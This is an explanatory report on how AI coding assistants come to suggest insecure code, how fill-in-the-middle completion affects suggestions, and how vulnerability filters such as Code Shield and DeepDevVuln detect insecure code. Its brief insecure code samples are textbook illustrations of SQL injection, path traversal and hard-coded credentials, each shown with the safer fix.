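# Do filters on AI coding assistants reduce insecure code suggestions?

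## How coding assistants come to suggest insecure code

An AI coding assistant runs inside a developer's editor, sends part of the developer's file to a language model and displays the model's continuation, which the developer can accept with a keystroke. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, made this kind of tool widely known. Some of the code that assistants suggest works but has security flaws that an attacker could exploit. One way vendors address this is with a vulnerability filter, which withholds or replaces a suggestion it flags as insecure before the developer sees it. How much a filter can achieve depends on where insecure suggestions come from, how often they occur and how well any tool can recognise them.

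### From the cursor to a suggestion

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The assistant picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the suggestion is complete. The input is the code before the cursor (the prefix) and, in many assistants, the code after it (the suffix). This includes comments, function names and imports, so a misspelt comment can change the suggestion.

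*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs from public documentation how the first Copilot generated suggestions. Copilot continuously scanned the open file and uploaded some of its lines along with the cursor's position. The model returned several candidates, which Copilot ranked by a score based on their token probabilities, and the highest-scoring candidate was the default. GitHub did not disclose how Copilot chose which lines to upload.

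OpenAI made Codex, the family of models behind the first Copilot, by training GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. Nothing in this training measures security. It teaches a model to predict what programmers wrote, including a great deal of flawed and outdated code. For example, programmers once considered the MD5 hashing algorithm adequate for storing passwords, then a single salted round of SHA-256. They now prefer slow methods such as bcrypt, but the old code is still on GitHub. When Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write registration pages that hash a password, 35 of the 40 programs from two of their three scenarios were vulnerable.

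Models also reproduce particular flawed programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, describes an experiment that replayed situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. The review reports that Copilot wrote the vulnerable version more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human developer would. Newer models also reproduce flawed code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports an expert audit of 20 failed attempts from each of six models, in which Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies of existing public code, including the vulnerability.

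The developer's own file also affects what the assistant suggests, perhaps more than anything else in the prompt. Pearce and colleagues took one task, deleting an email address from a database, and varied the surrounding code. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection, a flaw explained below. When the team added a safe database function above the cursor, the count was 0 of 18. With an unsafe function in the same place, it was 17 of 18. Comments about security did not help. With a note that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability, the count rose to 12 of 25. These samples are small, and only the two extreme results differ clearly from the rest, but the findings are consistent with a model that continues the patterns in its prompt.

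Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, observe that a model that writes an unsalted password hash can often point out the flaw when someone asks it to review the code. A second check on the finished suggestion therefore has some chance of catching what the first pass missed.

### Three weaknesses that recur

The American nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. Three CWE entries come up repeatedly in tests of coding assistants.

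SQL injection (CWE-89) arises when a program builds a database command by pasting user input into it:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. The usual fix is to pass the input separately so that the database treats it only as data: `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))`.

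Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a visitor reach files outside the folder that the programmer had in mind:

```python
name = request.args.get("name")
return open("images/" + name, "rb").read()
```

If code that serves images from a folder doesn't check the requested path, a request for `../../etc/passwd` can fetch a system file outside that folder. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) report that Google's Gemini produced code with this flaw. Given the same prompt, IBM's watsonx used a library function that refuses paths outside a given directory.

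Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) are passwords or keys written into the program itself:

```python
db = connect(host="db.example.com", user="admin", password="s3cret")
```

Anyone who can read the source can then log in. Safer code loads the password from outside the program, for instance with `os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"]`.

Hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path traversal are all serious flaws. Morkonda and colleagues list their severity as 9.8, 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10, respectively, using GitHub's method, which draws on the severity scores of known vulnerabilities of each type.

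### How researchers decide that code is insecure

Every study needs a security oracle, which is a way to decide whether code is insecure. The easiest option is a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL converts a program into a database that records the program's structure and how data can move through it. An analyst then runs queries against the database. For example, a query for SQL injection looks for paths by which user input can reach an SQL command without being safely handled. Simpler tools search the text of the code for suspicious patterns.

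Static analysers are better at detecting dangerous code than flaws caused by missing code, such as an omitted permission check, because missing code often leaves no pattern to match. This can leave many flaws undetected. In an earlier test of Copilot's code, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

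The alternative is a dynamic oracle, which runs the program on an attack input and checks the result. A failure is hard to dispute, but someone has to write a security test for each task, and the test covers only the attacks that person thought of.

Four measures describe how well an analyser or filter separates insecure code from secure code. The table applies them to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 suggestions, of which 400 are insecure. The flagging rates come from Rahman and colleagues, who measured them for static analysers, using executable security tests to determine which code was insecure.

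| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insecure | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Secure | 72 | 528 | 600 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of suggestions that are insecure before filtering, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of insecure suggestions that the tool flags, here 60 of 400, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of secure suggestions that it flags, here 72 of 600, or 12%. Precision is the share of flagged suggestions that are insecure, here 60 of 132, or about 45%.

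Flagging suggestions at random would give a precision of 40%, so this tool does only a little better than chance. Withholding all 132 flagged suggestions would lower the insecure share from 40% to 39%. Precision is also lower when fewer suggestions are insecure. If only 60 of the 1,000 suggestions were insecure, the same tool would flag 9 of them along with about 113 secure ones, for a precision near 7%. A filter limited to weaknesses with a recognisable form, such as the three above, could well do better than these general-purpose analysers did on a broad mix of flaws.

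### The 2021 Copilot benchmark

Pearce and colleagues published the first systematic study of the security of Copilot's code in August 2021, and later researchers have reused its tasks. The team wrote 89 scenarios, each an incomplete program that a naive but working completion could make vulnerable. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario, discarded those that would not compile, and kept 1,689 programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL and the rest, including all the hardware designs, by hand.

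| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 common software weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one SQL injection prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

Pearce and colleagues found that 40.73% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable overall. The rate was almost as high, at 39.33%, for its top-ranked suggestions, which a hurried developer is most likely to accept. Summed across the scenarios for each weakness in the first part of the study, 33 of 57 programs were vulnerable for SQL injection, 29 of 48 for path traversal and 23 of 65 for hard-coded credentials. Context strongly affected the results for hard-coded credentials. When the prompt already loaded its database password from the environment, 1 of 22 programs was vulnerable, compared with 11 of 22 without that code.

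The marking tended to be lenient. The study checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and gave unfinished or ambiguous code the benefit of the doubt. It did not check whether the programs worked. It also left out seven of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, mostly because judging them requires more than a single source file.

The 40% figure is the rate of vulnerable code on risky tasks, though it is often repeated as though it described Copilot's output in general. The researchers chose scenarios in which a vulnerability was possible, and they call those scenarios artificial. An assistant has few chances to introduce an SQL injection when a developer is renaming variables or formatting dates. The rate in everyday work is therefore probably a good deal lower, but this experiment does not show by how much.

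The benchmark has held up better as a way to compare tools. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) reran the benchmark's Python scenarios on a newer Copilot. Other researchers rewrote the scenarios as plain-English requests, the form that Morkonda and colleagues used. The original results also serve as a baseline because they predate February 2023, when GitHub announced two changes to Copilot together: a vulnerability filter and fill-in-the-middle completion, which uses the code before and after the insertion point.

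### How often 2026 models write insecure code

Recent academic studies mostly test security by running the code, and they count only programs that work. Their figures are therefore more meaningful than Copilot's 40%, but not directly comparable with it. Rahman and colleagues collected 899 tasks with executable security tests. Among working programs from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, between 24% and 60% failed a security test. The rate was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though those two figures are based on only 80 tasks. Roughly a third of the working solutions from agents, in which a model works through a task over many steps, were insecure.

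Other work from the same month reports rates in the middle of that range. *SecReason* (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering on CWEval, a benchmark that pairs each task with an attack, and found that 13.2% to 35.6% of their working programs were insecure. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval's 119 tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. No family eliminated the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure, and some of the newest models failed on memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled.

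Other studies report higher figures. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 55.8% of the output was vulnerable on average, and 87% for integer arithmetic. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that the security company Checkmarx funded, which tested four 2026 models. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. More than half of the working answers were therefore insecure, even though these models were only slightly older than the two that scored 6% and 8%.

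Differences between models are unlikely to account for all of that. Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained only 6%. A benchmark's headline rate therefore depends largely on which tasks it includes. None of these benchmarks samples tasks in the proportions developers encounter, which makes it hard to set a single base rate for judging a filter.

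The figures most often quoted in the press come from Veracode, and they need the same caution. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. On average, the models passed 56% of the tasks and produced insecure code on the other 44%. They passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code supplied by an attacker. Veracode (2026) reported that the average had reached 62% by late October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the lead at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that the result for SQL injection barely changed and that Veracode's announcement omits the number of tasks in each category.

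Veracode sells code scanning and repair tools, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but its averages fall within the range of the academic results. The larger limitation for judging filters is that Veracode, like Santos de Moura and colleagues, tests models rather than the assistants built around them. A filter in a finished product therefore had no chance to block any of this code.

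## How fill-in-the-middle completion differs from prefix-only completion

Developers rarely write a file from top to bottom. They go back to add a condition or replace a line, so the cursor often has code on both sides. Prefix-only completion uses only the code before the cursor, while fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion also uses the code after it. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of code completion, treats these as the two main kinds of completion and considers FIM the better match for interactive editing. The difference matters for security because a line below the cursor can make a suggestion more or less likely to be safe.

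### The two methods as probabilities

Call the missing code the middle, and its tokens m1, m2 and so on up to mn. A prefix-only model gives the middle a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prefix and on the tokens already generated:

```text
P(middle | prefix)
  = P(m1 | prefix) × P(m2 | prefix, m1) × ... × P(mn | prefix, m1, ..., mn-1)
```

FIM adds the suffix to every condition:

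```text
P(middle | prefix, suffix)
  = P(m1 | prefix, suffix) × P(m2 | prefix, suffix, m1) × ...
```

Both methods generate the middle from left to right, one token at a time. They differ only in the information available at each step.

Bayes' rule connects the two. For any two candidate middles, A and B:

```text
P(A | prefix, suffix)     P(A | prefix)     P(suffix | prefix, A)
---------------------  =  -------------  ×  ---------------------
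P(B | prefix, suffix)     P(B | prefix)     P(suffix | prefix, B)
```

The suffix shifts the odds towards whichever candidate completion makes the following code more likely. A fill-in-the-middle (FIM) model follows this rule only roughly, because it learns from examples to predict the middle directly rather than calculating those odds.

### How a left-to-right model learns to fill a gap

A left-to-right model can use only the text that comes earlier in its input, which seems to rule out the suffix. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this at OpenAI by rearranging the training data and leaving the design of the model alone. Their procedure has four steps:

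1. Cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Move the middle to the end.
3. Put a special token in front of each part to mark where it starts, and another after the middle to mark the end.
4. Train the model in the usual way, to predict every token from the ones before it.

The model processes both the prefix and the suffix before it generates the middle. In an editor, the assistant sends the prefix and suffix with the same markers used in training, and the model then generates the code that goes between them.

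Training text can be cut between any two characters, even inside a word, which is useful because developers often pause halfway through a name. Bavarian and colleagues compared three ways of cutting, using tasks with gaps at random positions. Models trained with cuts between characters solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 10.2% for cuts between tokens and 1.5% for cuts between lines.

The parts can go in either of two orders. The names list the parts in sequence:

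| Order | What the model receives | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-suffix-middle (PSM) | The prefix, then the suffix | The middle, then the end token |
| Suffix-prefix-middle (SPM) | The suffix, then the prefix | The middle, then the end token |

SPM, which puts the suffix before the prefix, is faster while someone is typing. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuse them until something earlier in the input changes. Typing usually lengthens the prefix and leaves the suffix alone, so with the suffix first, the model has to process only the new characters. If the prefix came first, the model would also have to process the suffix again after each keystroke.

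SPM was also slightly more accurate. Models trained on equal amounts of both orders filled 59.5% of single-line gaps correctly in SPM order and 55.0% in PSM order. According to Bavarian and colleagues, this is probably because the middle follows directly from the prefix in SPM, as in ordinary text.

Stopping is harder for FIM than for prefix-only completion because a FIM suggestion has to end exactly where the suffix begins. A prefix-only suggestion can end at any sensible point, and an assistant can trim it to the last complete line. In FIM training, an end token always comes where the middle meets the suffix, so the model learns to produce the token there, and the assistant then stops generating.

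A fill-in-the-middle model sometimes fails to produce the end token. It may write its own ending without connecting to the suffix, or repeat the same lines until it reaches the length limit. Trimming the output does not help, because the trimmed code still doesn't connect to the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues recommend generating several candidates and preferring those that finish with the end token.

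### What FIM training costs

The FIM rate is the share of training documents that developers rearrange in this way. To test whether this rearrangement makes a model worse at ordinary completion, Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with FIM rates of 0% and 50%. They trained one set on code and another on natural language, for a total of 32 models, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

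The two groups predicted ordinary left-to-right text equally well at every size. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, their pass rates matched within the margin of error. In a further experiment with six FIM rates between 0% and 100%, rates up to 90% did not noticeably harm ordinary prediction. At 100%, when the models were trained on no documents in their normal order, ordinary prediction got worse, although HumanEval pass rates still did not change much.

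The proposed explanation is that splitting a document in effect produces three shorter documents, and the model still trains on left-to-right prediction of every token in them.

Higher FIM rates also made the models better at filling gaps. Raising the rate from 50% to 90% lifted the largest model's score from 73.0% to 75.1% on single-line gaps and from 40.6% to 44.1% on multi-line gaps. The team also tried 16 ways of teaching the skill to a model that had trained without FIM. Only one caught up with a model that had used FIM from the start, and it needed half as much training again, nearly all of it on rearranged documents.

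These models are small by current standards, and Bavarian and colleagues acknowledge that other benchmarks might reveal a drawback that theirs missed. One possibility is less secure code, since HumanEval checks only whether code works. The method still became standard in code models such as StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder.

### An example: one later line, two suggestions

The following example is constructed. A developer is writing a function that looks up a user by name and has left a gap, marked here with a block, where the query should go:

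```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = █
    cursor.execute(query, (name,))
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

(In this code, `cursor` is the usual Python name for the object that sends commands to a database. It has nothing to do with the cursor in the editor.)

Two candidates for the gap are a query with a placeholder and a query built by concatenation, which is open to SQL injection:

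```python
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s"
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A prefix-only model receives only the first line and `query =`. Both candidates are natural continuations. Suppose the model gives the placeholder a probability of 60% and the concatenated string 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

The line after the gap passes `name` to the database separately. The placeholder needs that value, but the concatenated string already contains the name, so most Python database libraries would raise an error if the line followed it. Suppose this line is 50 times as likely to follow the placeholder as the concatenated string. By the rule above, the odds of the safe query become 75 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

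Now change one line of the suffix:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = █
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

This time nothing supplies a value for a placeholder, so the database would receive a literal `%s` and reject the query, whereas the concatenated string would run. If the new line is 50 times as likely to follow the concatenated string as to follow the safe query, the odds of the safe query fall to 0.03 to 1, a probability of about 3%.

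In both versions, the suffix steers the model towards code that works. That code is also secure in the first version, while in the second the obvious way to make the function work is insecure. Some database libraries have functions that safely quote a value inside a query, but the usual fix is to change the `execute` line, which is outside the gap.

A prefix-only model would behave the same way in both files. It might write its own `execute` line, perhaps a safe one, and the developer would then have to remove the duplicate. FIM is therefore more convenient in the second file, but it may well be less secure there.

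Real models respond to such cues less reliably than the invented numbers imply, especially the small models that assistants need for speed. Sagtani, Mehrotra and Liu (2024), in *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning*, put the limit for a completion at about half a second, after which the developer has often typed something else. They tested two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder. Even with the relevant code from other files in the prompt, the one-billion-parameter model reproduced the original Python code 18% of the time and the seven-billion-parameter model 35%.

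Sagtani and colleagues also examined records from Cody, Sourcegraph's coding assistant, and found that users accepted suggestions less often than average for function calls and `if` statements, and more often than average for `return` statements. Programs run database queries through function calls and usually check permissions with `if` statements, so FIM may be weaker in some of the code that matters most for security. However, acceptance is only a rough guide to quality, and the team did not study security.

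### Better completions, but no evidence of safer ones

There is good evidence that the suffix improves completions. Bavarian and colleagues found that their models predicted the middle more accurately when given the suffix as well as the prefix. *Repoformer* (2024) reports a test of two larger models, CodeGen and StarCoder, on completing function calls and whole functions. Adding the code after the gap greatly improved the results, whether or not the prompt also included code from other files. StarCoder, whose training included FIM, gained more than CodeGen.

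Tests that score a model on how well it predicts the code a programmer wrote do not measure security, because a model that reproduces an insecure original gets full marks. Better prediction could therefore make suggestions more secure in well-written projects and less secure in badly written ones.

Researchers have shown that fill-in-the-middle produces better completions, but no published study appears to compare how often a model writes insecure code with and without the suffix.

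The closest evidence is about code above the cursor. In a small experiment, Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot tended to copy the safe or unsafe style of a nearby database function. Code below the gap very likely has some influence too, but a suffix is often less informative than a complete function, and the size of the effect could be very different. Whether the effect makes suggestions safer or less safe on average is also unknown, because that depends on how often developers leave gaps before safe code and before unsafe code.

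A simple direct test would give one FIM model the same tasks under four conditions: no suffix, a neutral suffix, a suffix that fits only secure code, and a suffix that fits only insecure code. Comparing Copilot before and after February 2023 cannot separate the effect of FIM from that of GitHub's vulnerability filter, because GitHub introduced both together.

### Flaws that FIM cannot repair

The second version of `find_user` shows a general limit of FIM. It inserts text at one place and leaves the surrounding code unchanged, in effect treating that code as correct. If the surrounding code has a flaw, the best-fitting insertion is often compatible with the flaw.

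*From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called search-and-replace infilling. The prompt marks the gap, and the model may change the ten or so lines around it. The model first copies the lines it will change, then writes a new version with the gap filled. The editor finds the copied lines in the file and replaces them with the new version. Because the copied lines show where to edit, the model doesn't need to give line numbers, which language models often get wrong.

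To test this, Zhang and colleagues planted errors in the lines near each gap in an existing completion benchmark. They scored the results by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference code, and by edit similarity, which gives partial credit.

| Model | Method | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | FIM | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, chat | Search-and-replace | 14.0 | 53.8 |
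| SRI-Coder, tuned for editing | Search-and-replace | 33.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, base | FIM | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat | Search-and-replace | 24.5 | 67.4 |

SRI-Coder is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 20,000 search-and-replace examples and general programming instructions. On the original benchmark, without the planted errors, it scored 57.6 for exact match, and the base model scored 57.1 using FIM. The large gap in the table therefore comes from the planted errors, not from a general difference in skill.

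The FIM models' zero scores are less striking than they look, because these models cannot change the damaged lines and so can hardly pass a test that rewards repairing them. The experiment does show that the editing models can often complete code and repair the surrounding lines in one step, although even the best of them failed to match the reference two times out of three.

The sample errors that Zhang and colleagues print are mostly lines with scrambled characters or swapped words, which no compiler would accept. `cursor.execute(query)` is a security problem, but it is also valid code that appears in many working programs, so there is much less in the line to prompt a model to change it. An editing model could rewrite it to pass the name separately, but this experiment did not test whether it would.

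Model size also limits search-and-replace. On a code completion benchmark scored mainly by running the code, search-and-replace scored 69.9% and FIM 70.0% with 32 billion parameters. With half a billion, search-and-replace scored 25.3% and FIM 35.0%. Both methods took about the same time in models of the same size, so editing need not be slower, but the smallest and fastest models do not handle the search-and-replace format well.

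### From completion to editing

In February 2025, GitHub introduced next edit suggestions, which predict the developer's next change, including deletions and rewrites. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) describes this as a move from tools that react to developers towards tools that anticipate what they will do. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports training a model on fill-in-the-middle tasks in two formats, chat and search-and-replace edits, and finding that search-and-replace performed better at the same scale.

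Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) gives the most detailed account of a current product. Copilot had been using three separate models for completion at the cursor, edits within a few lines of it, and edits further away. The editor always tried the completion model first. In one example, a developer has typed `Fa` as the name of a new class in a file about feeding fish to penguins. The completion model can only continue from those letters and suggests `FastingPenguin`. The new unified model replaces them with `Fish`.

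The new model handles all three jobs. Its input includes the current file, excerpts from files the developer recently viewed, and recent edits. It returns a list of changes, each with a file, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. A single response can complete a line at the cursor and correct another line further down, which the second version of `find_user` needs.

Microsoft tested the model on randomly selected users. Merging the two editing models cut the time before a suggestion appeared by 6.77%. Adding completion, along with changes to the editor, cut the number of suggestions users dismissed by 10.06%, although that result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The metrics cover speed, acceptance, dismissal and how much accepted code users kept, but not security.

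Completion at the cursor still accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities for a suggestion, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* calls it the most widely used Copilot feature. Findings about completion therefore remain relevant, but they no longer cover everything an assistant suggests.

Editing models also take in more code than FIM models, so insecure patterns can enter the input in more ways. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, tested this with 410 scenarios based on real Java projects. They ran each scenario ten times on Zeta, the open model behind the Zed editor, and tried a sample of 120 by hand in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed. Averaged over 12 types of risk, Zeta's results were insecure in 74.44% of cases and the four editors' in 77.92%.

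Those rates don't represent everyday work, because the researchers designed each scenario to provoke a particular failure, much as Pearce and colleagues did in 2021, and counted some outcomes in which the tool left an old flaw in place. The results for individual scenarios are more informative. In one group of scenarios, the code at the cursor used safe database queries, but the recent edits included a query built by concatenation. Zeta copied the unsafe pattern in 33% of runs. The four editors copied it in 55% of cases on average, from none of ten in Zed to eight of ten in Cursor.

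Another group of tests bears on whether editing models, which can change any line in a file, repair existing flaws. Each file had the same vulnerability, such as SQL injection, in several places. The developer fixed the first one and then followed the tool's suggestions. The suggestions skipped other places that needed the same fix in 90% of runs with Zeta and 52.5% of tests with the four editors.

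Lyu and colleagues did not run the same tasks with the insecure code removed, so their results do not show how much of the problem comes from the extra context. Some of it comes from elsewhere. When they asked for encryption or hashing code with no insecure example in the input, Zeta still produced a weak method in 90% of runs, and the four editors did so in 57.5% of tests.

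## How a vulnerability filter decides what to block

A vulnerability filter works much like a spam filter. It estimates how likely each suggestion is to be insecure and blocks those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. It doesn't improve the code the model writes, and it protects much less against someone who deliberately disguises insecure code than against ordinary mistakes.

### One suggestion, step by step

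Suppose a developer is writing the `find_user` function from the previous section, and the model suggests building the query by concatenation. A typical filter would handle the suggestion like this:

1. The assistant passes the suggestion to the filter, sometimes with several alternatives.
2. The filter adds context, usually the code before the cursor. Pasting `name` into a query is dangerous if the name comes from a web form, but harmless if the program sets it to a fixed value.
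3. A judge, which may be a set of rules or a model, scores the suggestion. Say the score is 0.83, on a scale where 0 means secure and 1 means insecure.
4. The filter compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7 it flags this suggestion, and at 0.9 it lets the suggestion through.
5. The assistant shows the suggestion if it passed. Otherwise it shows nothing or offers a replacement.

When the assistant shows nothing, the developer may have no way to tell that a filter blocked a suggestion. All five steps also have to fit into the roughly half a second that Sagtani and colleagues allow for a completion, and generating the code takes most of that time. The short time left limits the choice of judge more than anything else.

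### Three kinds of judge

Pattern rules are the simplest way to decide what to block. An expert describes a dangerous piece of code, such as an SQL command built by joining strings with `+`, and the tool searches for matches. Meta's Code Shield works this way. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes it as covering seven programming languages and more than 50 CWEs, with a two-layer scan to keep delays short.

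*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for Code Shield's rules, based on 50 hand-labelled completions per language. Those figures are excellent for a filter, but the test was favourable because the completions came from a benchmark that uses the same rules for scoring. They therefore probably contain mostly the kinds of flaw that the rules describe.

A rule-based filter can block only the kinds of code its rules describe. *SecReason* tested the official rules for Semgrep, a popular analyser, on 888 working programs from six models, of which 324 were insecure. The rules flagged 36.7% of the insecure programs. The researchers then had an AI agent write new rules based on examples of the models' code, and the share flagged rose to 99.7%. When the agent wrote rules using only a random half of the tasks, the share flagged was 97.0% on that half and 7.0%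 on the other. A rule-based filter's accuracy on the code it was tuned for is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other code.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of secure and insecure code. It returns a score, which makes the threshold easy to adjust, and it can be small enough to run in milliseconds. It can also recognise variations that nobody wrote a rule for. But it does not explain its scores, and its developers have to retrain it to cover new kinds of flaw.

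The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the code has a vulnerability. This needs no training data, and the model may detect flaws that are rare in labelled collections. But it is the slowest and most expensive option, and the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Why unfinished code defeats ordinary analysers

It might seem simplest to run an existing analyser such as CodeQL on every suggestion. The trouble is that code in an editor is often in a state like this:

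```python
def show_user():
    name = request.args.get("name")
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
```

A programmer can already spot the SQL injection here, but an analyser usually begins by parsing the file into a tree that represents its grammatical structure. The last line has no closing bracket, so a standard Python parser rejects the whole file and the analyser has no tree to search.

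In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain how three common tools depend on that structure. Bandit runs its checks on the tree, Semgrep matches rules that follow the language's syntax, and CodeQL builds its database from the code. Their system runs an analyser after each new line, but only when the code so far is valid. A filter can wrongly treat code as clean when the analyser reports no problems only because it could not parse the code.

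In *SecReason*, Semgrep found 78.8% of the vulnerable samples among complete Python programs and 39.2% among incomplete snippets. When the researchers separately scanned the valid statements inside the same snippets, recall rose to 54.4%, so broken syntax explains a good part of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the two sets contained different code.

One filter uses a parser that isolates the damaged part of a file and keeps the rest. Rules that need only one statement, such as a ban on MD5, run as soon as the statement is complete. Rules that trace data from one statement to another wait until the function or code block ends. Scanning took at most 3.2% of the time the models needed to generate the code. *DeVAIC* (2024) instead uses detection rules written specifically for incomplete snippets of AI-generated code.

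Even when the code parses, the filter may lack information it needs. The line that reads `name` from a web request may be in another file, and the developer may not have written the permission check yet. An assistant that uses fill-in-the-middle has the code below the cursor, so its filter could insert the suggestion and scan the whole file. That would help when the code below the cursor is finished, but not when the developer is halfway through a new function.

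### DeepDevVuln: CodeQL's verdicts without the complete file

The best-documented vulnerability classifier for unfinished code is DeepDevVuln, which Microsoft researchers built to check code as a developer types. Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) describe its design and its use in a VS Code extension in *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*. They do not say that it is the filter in GitHub Copilot.

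Chan and colleagues used CodeQL's results on complete projects, where it works well, to train a small model to predict those results from code fragments. The labels came from LGTM, a GitHub service that ran CodeQL on public repositories. The dataset has about 510,000 vulnerable examples and 5 million others in seven languages. JavaScript and Python account for about four-fifths of the vulnerable examples, while Ruby has only 137.

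Suggestions in an editor often continue from a half-typed word. To imitate this, the researchers took a complete unit of code, such as a function or an `if` statement, and cut it in two at a random character. If CodeQL had found a vulnerability, they made the cut before it. The part before the cut became the context, and the part after it became the block to judge. In the paper's example, the cut falls inside the word `connection`, so the context ends in `con` and the block begins with `nection.query(`.

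The model receives the context and the block as separate inputs, with a special token between them. This separation matters because the filter has to judge whether the new code is insecure, not whether the file already was. A model that received undivided text could easily flag a safe suggestion because of an old flaw above it.

Fewer than 10% of the examples were vulnerable, so a model could score over 90% accuracy by calling everything secure. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues trained the model on all the vulnerable examples and an equal number of secure ones in each pass, changing the secure examples each time. They also kept all the code from each repository in the same set (training, validation or test) and removed training examples that matched test examples.

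DeepDevVuln is a version of CodeBERT, an older model pre-trained on code and its documentation. It has under 100 million parameters, far fewer than the models that write the suggestions. Chan and colleagues chose this size for speed, because developers may miss a warning that arrives late.

The design has two weaknesses that more training data of the same kind would not fix. One is that the model learns CodeQL's mistakes along with its successes. If CodeQL overlooks a missing permission check, the training data labels that code as secure. The other is that the context stops where the block begins, so the model has no information about the code below. Suppose the suggestion is this line:

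```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s"
```

Whether it leads to an SQL injection depends on what comes next:

```python
cursor.execute(query, (order_id,))   # safe: the value travels separately
cursor.execute(query % order_id)     # unsafe: % pastes the value into the query
```

If the code above the cursor is the same in both files, DeepDevVuln has to give the suggestion the same score in both, so it will either miss the unsafe combination or block the safe one. For the same reason, it can raise a false alarm when a suggestion builds a file path and the next line, already in the file, checks that the path is inside the right folder. Adding the code below the cursor as a third input would be an obvious fix, but Chan and colleagues did not test this.

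### The offline test of six detectors

Chan and colleagues compared DeepDevVuln with five alternatives based on larger OpenAI models of the time. Two, based on Codex and text-davinci-003, received only a question about the code. Two others also received worked examples, and the fifth was a version of Codex fine-tuned on 30,000 examples from the training set.

The test set had 100 vulnerable snippets and 906 others. The researchers took the vulnerable ones from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) titled as fixes for a particular type of flaw, and checked them by hand. The others were random pieces of one to ten lines from files in which CodeQL had found nothing.

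| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepDevVuln | Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 58.87% | 63% | 5% |
| CodexVuln | Fine-tuned Codex | 69.56% | 48% | 2% |
| CodexZero | Codex, question only | 11.08% | 98% | 87% |
| CodexFew | Codex, 8 examples | 23.91% | 95% | 33% |
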